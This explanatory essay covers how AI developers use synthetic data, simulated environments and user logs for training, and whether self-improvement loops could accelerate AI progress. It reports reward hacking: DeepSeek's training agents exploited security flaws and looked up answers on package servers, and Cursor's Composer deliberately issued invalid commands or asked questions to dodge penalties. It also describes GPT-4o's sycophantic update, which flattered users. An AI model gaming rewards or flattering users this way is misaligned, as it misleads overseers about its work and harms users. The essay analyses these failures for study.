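Moonshot's pipeline for teaching Kimi K2 to use tools is one of the best documented. The researchers first collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub. Each description gives a model the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs. The researchers then used models to invent over 20,000 more tools. The models started with broad categories such as financial trading and robot control, divided these into specific applications and wrote tools for each. An invented tool might take the number of a rented flat and return its repair bookings, although no such booking system exists.

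Next, the researchers created thousands of agents by writing varied instructions and giving each agent its own combination of tools. For each agent, the pipeline generated tasks from simple to complex, along with a rubric listing what counts as success, which tools the agent should use and what to check along the way. For example, an agent with the repair tool might have to move a boiler repair to a day that suits both tenant and plumber. The rubric could require the agent to check both calendars before changing the booking.

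A second model plays the user, with its own personality and style. It might mention only halfway through the conversation that Thursday is impossible. Another model simulates the tools. When the agent moves the repair, the simulator returns a confirmation and records the change, so a later request shows the new date. It also introduces some randomness, so a call may fail or only partly succeed and the agent has to recover.

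Finally, a judge model compares each whole trajectory with the rubric, and the pipeline keeps only those that pass. This produced tens of thousands of examples for fine-tuning.

This design is weak because models supply the tool, the user and the judge. If the simulator misrepresents how booking systems behave, the judge will probably make the same mistake, and Kimi K2 will learn to use software that works differently from the real thing. The Moonshot researchers acknowledge that simulation has limited fidelity. For programming, where accuracy matters most and is easiest to get, they also ran agents in real sandboxes that execute the code and report which tests pass. Those results provide information from outside the models, which the simulated tools mostly can't.

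### Training a model to build tasks

DeepSeek went further by training its model to construct tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment and a way of verifying the result. Over repeated rounds of training, its researchers rewarded the model for making tasks that were hard enough and had no serious flaws in any of the three parts. The model has the same role as the proposer in the self-play experiments, but in a production system. The researchers say that it is beginning to show an ability to create its own training tasks but remains "far from perfect" at it.

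Several agents share the work of building a coding task:

- The first agent examines a public software project, or a recorded session in which somebody worked with a coding agent. It checks whether the project runs and whether a machine could verify the work, then picks a starting point and designs a change. It also specifies tests that should fail before the change and pass afterwards, and others that must pass throughout.
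- Another agent sets up the project in an isolated container, writes the test code and the task description, and removes anything that would reveal the solution.
- Several more agents attempt the task. An inspector then reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description, and loopholes.
- If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for checking.

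DeepSeek also audits a task again whenever a new training run uses it, because the new attempts may expose flaws that earlier ones did not. This seems sensible, since proposers in the self-play experiments wrote some useless tasks.

DeepSeek's researchers report that agents in training also frequently tried to earn rewards without doing the work. Some exploited recently published security flaws, and some found answers on servers that distribute software packages. The researchers responded by tightening the limits on what each sandbox can access, and they count an attempt as failed if the agent crashes its environment. So even when tests execute real code, developers have to keep preventing the model they are training from exploiting them.

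### How much survives checking

NVIDIA gives the clearest figures on how much data its filters discard. Greco and colleagues describe a general tool for producing synthetic data and the datasets it supplied for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The table lists four of these datasets, with test scores from before and after the training that used them.

| Skill | Candidates | Kept | Score before | Score after |
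|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a strict data format (JSON) | – | 9,949 | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 300,000 | 96,500 | 26.8% | 41.8% |
| Web search over many steps | 50,000 starting points | about 7,000 | – | – |
| Questions about long documents | – | about 11.4 million | 26.3% | 59.0% |

For the database queries, the pipeline first chose an industry, a level of difficulty and a writing style. Models then wrote a request, a database layout with deliberate irregularities (such as dates stored as text) and a query to answer the request. A program checked the syntax, and five model judges scored the quality. Together, these checks rejected about 68% of the candidates.

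The search data lost even more. Each item began as a chain of four to eight linked facts in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. A model turned the chain into a question and disguised the intermediate names so that an agent couldn't just follow them. The 50,000 chains yielded 24,000 questions, and agents searching the live web produced about 7,000 valid trajectories, or 14% of the number of chains, averaging about 12 tool calls each. This pipeline does bring in facts from outside the model, because the chains come from Wikidata and the search results come from the web.

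Other developers check far less. The K2-Horizon team names diversity and grounding in real data as its principles, and many of its pipelines have no verification at all. The GLM-5 developers report that over 90% of their environments were correctly constructed, but an environment that runs properly can still contain a poor task. How much checking is needed may depend on the data. A model may learn something from a trajectory based on a real software project even if the agent fails, whereas it learns a wrong answer from a wrong database query. But since each developer used its own method on its own model, the reports can't show whether NVIDIA's strict filters or K2-Horizon's greater volume improves a model more for the same computation.

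### Closed laboratories and spending on data

Leaders of the top closed laboratories have made broader claims. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article from July 2026, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Neither man gives a figure for training data in these remarks, and both help lead companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The Transformer article also reports that the major companies routinely use their largest models to produce training data for smaller, cheaper ones.

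*OpenForgeRL* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, describes a pipeline in which Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 builds environments for training other agents. Claude drafts tasks, writes the tool servers, creates imitation websites and files, and adds a script that scores the result. Other steps remove weak proposals and run the tasks, because many faults are hard to detect without running them. Claude can therefore do most of the work of building environments, though the paper doesn't show how much of Anthropic's own training data it makes.

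Estimates of what AI companies spend on data are rough. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, which is consistent with willdepue's estimate of roughly $7 billion. They spend tens of billions on computation, and the article cites unattributed guesses that around 20% of compute goes to generating data. At that share, a company with a $20 billion compute budget would spend $4 billion on generating data, not counting staff time. If the guesses are anywhere near right, the large developers together already spend more on making data with their own machines than on buying it from outside suppliers. But they keep increasing their outside purchases, so the two kinds of data don't seem to be close substitutes yet.

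### The shortage of experts

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers. He told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can build them. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Writing the tasks requires people skilled at such attacks, and he said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He said the limit may eventually ease, but rushing the work today would "just produce slop".

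McIntyre sells environments, so he benefits if customers believe that good ones are scarce and hard to automate. But his account fits what developers report, and they have more reason to emphasise automation. The OpenForgeRL researchers found that a model asked to invent tasks from scratch tended to produce infeasible or unoriginal ones, so they gave it existing material to browse, including 22,000 instructions from an earlier dataset. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for semiconductor engineering that starts from real work scenarios reviewed by experts. Moonshot used expert-written instructions and rubrics, and checked synthetic programming problems with human-written tests from its pretraining data. DeepSeek brought in more specialists to define what good pretraining data looks like. Its model still trails much larger ones on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge,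 as one would expect if expert-made tasks were scarce.

However, models can turn a small amount of expert work into useful training data. NVIDIA's researchers combined hand-written instructions with answer formats in 50 ways, and models generated variations of these. Training on the resulting data roughly halved a model's sensitivity to how a request is worded. The security company CrowdStrike already had database queries written by its analysts, so it used a model to write a plain-language description of each one. A model fine-tuned on the pairs wrote valid queries 96% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored only 2.50 out of 5 for whether its queries had the right meaning, while Claude scored 2.35.

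In both cases people supplied the part that needed judgement or experience, and models generated more data from it. R-Few divided the work the same way. How long this division of labour can last depends on the field. Programmers have left an enormous public record of problems and solutions, but much of what a chip engineer or a good red teamer knows isn't written down. Models can write more variations on tasks experts have already described, but developers who want to cover a new field still have to find somebody who knows it.

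### Few controlled comparisons

A developer could measure what synthetic data contributes by training the same model with and without it, using the same amount of computation. Moonshot published one small comparison of this kind. Its researchers trained an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% accuracy. Ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.39%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.94%.

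About 70% of the improvement therefore came from replacing the original with one rewrite, and the rest came from having ten versions. If rewriting helped mainly by avoiding repetition, most of the improvement should have come from having ten versions. Perhaps the rewrite presented the facts more clearly, or the rewriting model added some knowledge of its own. This was a single test, and Moonshot's final training used at most two rewrites of each factual collection, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much rewriting contributed to the finished model.

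NVIDIA's before-and-after scores are weaker evidence, because training on almost any relevant examples should help. *Autodata* used a better control, ordinary synthetic questions. The large improvement on long documents also came from several rounds of new data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it can't all be attributed to the new data.

DeepSeek makes the strongest claim. Its researchers left their post-training algorithms almost unchanged and attribute "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more verifiable synthetic data and environments. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. But the model also had a new architecture and new pretraining data, and the researchers report that scores kept rising as they used more computation for reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of better tasks from that of longer training, they would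 have to train the same base model on the old tasks for just as long. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency (roughly, how much performance a given amount of computation produces) over Kimi K2, and attributes it to changes in architecture, training and data together.

The reports leave little doubt that developers now routinely use models to make training data, especially for agents, but few of them isolate the effect of doing so. Outsiders can't easily measure that effect themselves. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* points out that the developers of the leading models it cites have released neither their synthetic datasets nor detailed accounts of how they made them.

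## What usage and interaction logs add

Developers can also get human knowledge from the people who already use their models. In a usage log, the user's input provides contingent information about what people want and where the model fails them.

A chatbot's log is mostly text, but a coding tool can also record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and whether the edit stayed in the code. If the model works as an agent, the log contains the full sequence of its actions and their results.

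*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% were retries with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail, and 4.8% were retries without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, so users in many long conversations are probably trying repeatedly to get one thing right.

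Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who leaves without reacting may have found what they needed or may have given up. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that users often leave this way, or give only a coarse signal such as copying the whole answer.

### From a log to training data

Developers can use logs to choose training tasks, to collect good sessions for fine-tuning, to train a reward model (a model that predicts how much people will like an answer), or to run reinforcement learning directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that combines the first three to train the chatbots that play fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025.

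For each version, the system samples recent conversations, filters out unsafe or identifying content and discards prompts that closely resemble others. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Models then write several new answers to each logged prompt, and the best one enters the fine-tuning set if its score is high enough. Reinforcement learning follows, using logged prompts and the same kind of scoring.

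Most of the text that the new model learns to write therefore comes from other models, and most of the judgments come from paid annotators. The logs mainly supply the requests, so training on logs in this system is largely a way to produce synthetic data about things people actually ask.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its customers' reactions more directly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

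0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This method's mathematics requires reactions to the current model's suggestions, not an older model's. Cursor therefore releases an updated model to users, collects their reactions and trains it again, repeating the cycle every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. The model became better at withholding bad suggestions, but the figures don't show that it became better at programming.

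In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from user interactions. Every new version must pass regression tests before release. In a live trial with Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

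These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that simulated environments remain the main way to train such models. They value live training because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. A simulated environment can run a program and report an error, but it can't easily reproduce a programmer who rejects working code because it clashes with the rest of the project.

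### How much the users' words add

Logs could improve a model through the requests themselves or through users' comments on the answers. Jin and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the two. They took WildChat requests that had led to a retry with feedback and had Llama 3.1 8B write an improved answer to each. The prompt included the earlier answer and the user's feedback in one version and neither in the other. They then trained the model to prefer the new answers to the old ones.

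The table gives the results as scores out of 100. On the held-out conversations, the score is the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the new model's answer above ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Held-out user conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
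| New answers written without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| New answers written with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Feedback accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on the users' own conversations, or about 29%, and made almost no difference on the standard tests. Most of the benefit came from training on real requests, which a developer can do without knowing what users thought of the answers. The variety of users also mattered, as a model trained on conversations with 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from ten people.

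The experiment may understate the value of feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. Those messages responded to ChatGPT's answers, so some of the complaints may not have applied to the replacements. The same study reports that feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that feedback came from simulated users and was based on errors that paid annotators had marked. This result is evidence that pointing out mistakes helps, but it doesn't show that ordinary logs contain enough such corrections.

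*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined the feedback more directly by asking two models to revise answers in 1,000 real cases where a user had complained, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 26% to 53%. The stronger model fixed more of the problems by itself, so feedback helped it less.

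This study tested only revision and did not train a model on the results. The figures are rough because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. On the real conversations, its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On artificial errors with known corrections, agreement was much better (0.81), and feedback still helped. Telling the small model only that something was wrong raised its success rate on these errors from 49.2% to 59.5%.

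### Useful corrections that look like noise

Users can be wrong, change their minds or want something that suits only them. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a developer shouldn't conclude that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model kept 47.9% of the feedback.

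Filtering is therefore essential. In a separate comparison by Jin and colleagues, training on users' feedback improved results on the held-out conversations by 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without that step. However, such a filter can also remove the most informative corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections they would not have produced themselves.

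Wang and colleagues call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". They ask a model to predict what users would want, then measure how far the actual feedback differs from the prediction. Suppose half of all feedback is good, and good feedback is nine times as likely as bad feedback to fall close to the prediction. By Bayes' rule, the bad share of the feedback in that region is

1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

When feedback differs greatly from the model's prediction, good and bad feedback may be about equally common, so the bad share stays at 50%. A developer can safely train on feedback close to the prediction, but can't be sure that training on feedback far from it is safe. Wang and colleagues train the model directly on the safer groups of logs. They use the other groups to train a separate critic, which comments on the model's drafts without changing the model.

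An outside check can help show whether a user's correction is right. A coding tool can run the tests after the correction, and a developer can look for the same complaint from many unrelated people. Agreement among users is weaker evidence than a test, because many people can make the same wrong correction.

### Old logs and new models

Logs lose value as models and users change. Meta tested this by training two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with its latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live trial, Nie and colleagues found that training on the newer prompts raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, by 10.6% more than training on the older ones. It raised engagement breadth, which is based on how regularly people used the service, by 1.6% more.

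The company's reward models also went out of date. One trained on data up to November 2024 picked the annotators' preferred answer 61.9% of the time in the next batch of stored conversations, from December. After it was trained on that batch, its accuracy was 74.2%. On live conversations with annotators, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. Part of the rise may reflect familiarity with the new batch, but the low scores beforehand suggest that annotators' judgments from one month are a poor guide to their judgments the next month.

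Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved engagement in week-long trials with randomly chosen users. Each version also changed other things, including the training method and the ability to generate images, so the trials don't isolate the logs' effect. No study cited here compares otherwise identical frontier models trained with and without their developer's own logs.

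### Approval and quality

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

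The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several other changes, including fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations, each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates their effect.

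Testing with users didn't catch the sycophancy, because the users who tried the new model liked it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the user trial had gone well. It has since said that it will let such doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

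Ratings record whether a user liked an answer at the time. Good answers often get good ratings, but someone who asks whether to leave a job may rate agreement more highly than a list of risks. If they regret the decision months later, the rating won't reflect that. Nie and colleagues found a related bias at Meta. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict ratings learned to favour pleasantries. Meta ended up using such predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

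Models can also learn to exploit behavioural signals. Cursor at first threw away any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by deliberately issuing invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking questions instead of writing any. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people who need working code complain. This is plausible for programming, but the GPT-4o episode shows that it doesn't hold when the trick is to please the users themselves.

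Higher engagement doesn't imply greater ability either. Meta's character model became better at conversation, as intended, but somewhat worse at other skills. The last version before the public launch scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. Most of its other scores fell less.

### How much usable data the logs contain

OpenAI reported that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending roughly 18 billion messages a week on ChatGPT's consumer plans, which comes to about 936 billion a year. In WildChat, opening requests averaged 725 characters and retries with feedback averaged 272, or about 180 and 70 tokens at four characters per token. If the average message is 100 tokens long, users write about 94 trillion tokens a year. This is about twice DeepSeek's 45-trillion-token pretraining corpus and nearly a third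 of the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for all usable public text. The model's replies would add several times as much, but they are its own output.

A model would learn very little from most of this text. The table estimates how much generally useful feedback is left after rough discounts. The 26.5% comes from WildChat and the 47.9% from the study of complaints. The shares for privacy and repetition are assumptions.

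| What remains | Messages a year | Tokens a year |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages | 936 billion | 94 trillion |
| Half, after opt-outs, deletions and privacy filters | 468 billion | 47 trillion |
| Retries with feedback (26.5%, at 70 tokens each) | 124 billion | 8.7 trillion |
| Feedback that applies to everyone (47.9%) | 59 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| One in ten, after removing near-repeats | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion |

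The final figure is about 1% of DeepSeek's corpus, so logs of this kind can't do much to relieve a shortage of pretraining text. But six billion corrections would be an enormous supply for the later stages of training. The K2-Horizon team used 106 million documents and trajectories for all its training after the main pretraining run. About 120 million corrections would remain even if privacy rules removed 90% of the messages instead of half and only one correction in a hundred was distinct.

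The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. WildChat's users may not resemble ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT's traffic has probably changed since 2025. A correction makes sense only alongside the request and answer before it, and including them adds tokens but little new information. The estimate also leaves out requests that drew no feedback, although these are still useful as tasks.

Simple reactions contain less information than their number suggests. An accepted or rejected suggestion carries at most one bit. Even if all of Cursor's 400 million daily requests led to a suggestion that the user accepted or rejected, those reactions would total at most 50 megabytes a day. They are also noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress.

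### Who may train on the logs

The main developers treat personal accounts differently from business ones. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and it exempts temporary chats. Google has a similar arrangement for its Gemini app. Anthropic used to leave consumer chats out of training unless the user opted in or its safety systems flagged the conversation. In August 2025 it asked people on Claude's free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, with the permission switch on by default. If they allow it, Anthropic can train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions and keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days.

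By default, these companies don't train on data from business plans or, generally, from paid access through programming interfaces. Cursor's privacy mode also keeps a customer's code out of training. These exclusions matter more than their share of messages suggests, because models do much of their longest and most specialised work for businesses. A developer may have billions of homework questions but comparatively few records of a chip design or an insurance claim from start to finish. It can still ask a business for permission to train on its data, or pay for that permission.

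The law also limits training on these logs. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful basis for processing personal data, including to train a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a company's legitimate interests can provide that basis, as long as the processing is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh those interests. People have a right to object when a company uses their data on this basis. The United States has no comparable general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

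Removing names from logs doesn't fully protect privacy. The dates and details in a complaint about a refund letter may identify the customer, but they also make the complaint informative. Strict privacy filters are therefore likely to remove some of the specific facts that make logs valuable.

### Whether a large user base gives a lasting lead

A large user base helps most with rare tasks. To measure a preference between two answers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 9,600 verdicts. If one message in a million concerns a particular kind of task, and every such message yields a clear verdict, a developer with 18 billion messages a week would have enough in four days. A competitor with 1% of the traffic would need a year, and by then the verdicts would be about an old model. For common tasks, both would have enough data within hours, and the larger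 company would gain little from having more.

Since old logs lose value quickly, a developer's lead depends more on keeping its users than on how many it had in the past. A developer that stopped training new models but kept its products running would still collect new logs, while one that lost its users would soon have only logs from models no longer in use. Competitors can obtain some substitutes, such as public collections like WildChat or paid testers, but neither gives them reactions to their own latest model from people using it for real work.

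Cursor shows that a smaller company with a specialised product can compete. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding tasks. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. But the article doesn't attribute this to user data, and Cursor also trained its models extensively in simulated environments. The measured gains from live training on Composer 1.5 were only a few percent, which seems too small to explain a large competitive lead, although small gains could add up over many cycles.

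Synthetic data can't supply the facts about particular situations that users' messages contain, such as which sentence in a shop's letters customers keep misreading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that users' feedback contains something that distillation and self-improvement could not supply. Their evidence is indirect, namely that models often fail to recognise corrections based on this feedback.

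Users can only report failures they notice, though. Most people can spot a wrong date in a letter, but very few can spot a gap in a proof or tell that a proposed drug will fail. As models take on harder work, a growing share of their mistakes may go unreported. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help where the result shows whether the work succeeded, as with software that runs or crashes. In research, where a result may take months to check, logs will contribute much more slowly.

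## Growth models and trend data: whether the loop speeds up progress

Suppose a developer's models normally improve by 15 points a year on a capability scale. The developer then finds a better way to rewrite its training text, and its next model gains an extra 5 points. The developer is now four months ahead of where it would have been. A year later it is still four months ahead, because the following model improves by the usual 15 points. The new method has raised the level of capability without changing the speed of progress. Progress would be faster if the models gained more than 15 points every year, and it would accelerate only if the yearly gain kept growing.

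On the evidence so far, rewriting training data probably raises only the level of AI capability, while tasks and environments that models build are more likely to affect how fast it improves.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Let each generation of models add r times as much capability as the generation before it. If the first adds 10 points, the total after n generations is

10 × (1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ⁻¹).

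| r | Gain from the tenth generation | Total after ten generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 32 | levels off at about 33 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 24 | 159 | grows faster and faster |

Real developers also add chips, staff and human data every year. Suppose these outside inputs contribute 5 points per generation, and the loop adds half of the previous generation's gain. The gains are then 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10. In general, they approach b/(1 − r), where b is the outside contribution and r is the fraction of the previous gain that the loop adds, provided r is below 1. A loop with r = 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the pace of progress, but the pace levels off, so after a few generations a chart of cumulative results would be nearly a straight line.

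Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out when improvements amplify one another, for AI research as a whole rather than for data alone. The key quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ.

Here a measures how much a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and release, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. In a data loop, χ would be low if filters had to discard most of the tasks a model generated, and σ would rise as the model used up the kinds of task it could invent, which may be why self-play often levels off.

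Burtsev also shows that developers can form an amplifying loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose two developers each get 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Training on rivals' outputs is one way for improvements to spread between developers. But if a follower learns from a leader and the leader gets nothing back, the combined number stays at 0.7, so distillation by followers doesn't by itself speed up the frontier.

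### Time per generation and bottlenecks

The ratio r doesn't account for how long each generation takes. If r is 1.1 but each generation takes 20% longer than the last, the pace in points per year falls by about 8% from one generation to the next. If r is 0.9 but each generation takes 20% less time, the pace rises by 12.5%. The total gain in the second case can't exceed 100 points, and all of it would arrive within five times the length of the first generation. Shorter generations can therefore speed up progress for a while even when the gains are shrinking.

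Long cycles can also make an amplifying loop slow. Burtsev finds that the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time before the improvement leads to better research. This limit holds however much research a developer does per month. With a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least 3.6 years to double if R = 1.1, but could double every six months if R = 2.

The length of a cycle depends on its slowest parts. Suppose that 30% of the time spent on data work needs people or real-world events, and AI makes the other 70% ten times faster. The work then takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original time, which makes it 2.7 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the work would be only 3.3 times faster. If data work fills 40% of the development cycle and nothing else changes, making that work 2.7 times faster makes the whole cycle about a third faster.

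Doing several steps at once shortens the cycle, but it can't be shorter than its longest step. The 30% may also shrink as people move from writing tasks to reviewing them, though the shortage of experts limits how far. So the share that is hard to automate matters more than how fast the automated part becomes.

### How growth models treat data

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied whether AI progress would speed up through software alone, without extra hardware, once AI has taken over AI research. They call such a speed-up a "software intelligence explosion". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

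The outcome depends on the returns to software research, which Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^λ, the returns are λ. Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of research they do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/λ − 1) times as long as the one before. With λ = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With λ = 1, all doublings take equally long, and with λ = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. Published estimates of λ fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

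According to Ho, such growth models treat software progress as the result of research effort, or of research effort and the compute for experiments. They don't include data as a separate input. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data as part of software progress, so these models in effect treat it as something researchers can produce by doing more research. That is reasonable for a new web filter or a pipeline that writes coding tasks, but wrong for a record of how patients fare over a year, which can't be collected any sooner by adding automated researchers.

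*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumes that automated research can solve the data problem quickly, which is the point in dispute. In Transformer's summary of the scenario, AI first learns to automate AI research, and within months it makes synthetic data and environments for its successors and develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

In the basic growth model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The paper calculates the strength of a loop like this by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper also explicitly includes data as an input to capability, and a shortage of data could weaken the loop.

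The fullest version of the model adds a loop through the economy. More capable AI raises revenue, revenue brings in more data, and data makes AI more capable. As an illustration, if a 1% gain in capability raised revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, this loop would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the combined strength of all the loops exceeds 1, so in this example data would contribute a tenth of what is needed.

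The equations have no direct link for data that a model writes itself. One could be added. Its strength would be how much more useful data a 1% gain in capability produces, multiplied by how much more capability 1% more data produces. The rewriting experiments suggest the first factor is small for rewrites, and Cunningham and colleagues list the second among the numbers researchers still need to estimate. They think filtering web text gives a one-time gain, but that developers may be able to automate the production of data for later training.

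They also make a rough estimate of the basic loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many tests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They also estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Progress is then self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least

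1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. They think even this is very likely too high. Salaries are also only part of the research budget. If they make up a third of it, as in one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the 9% falls to about 3% for research as a whole.

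The threshold is uncertain too. Ho's best guess is that efficiency now grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But research effort has probably sped up as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew sixfold a year, the threshold would be about 12%. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain acceleration, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish that firmly.

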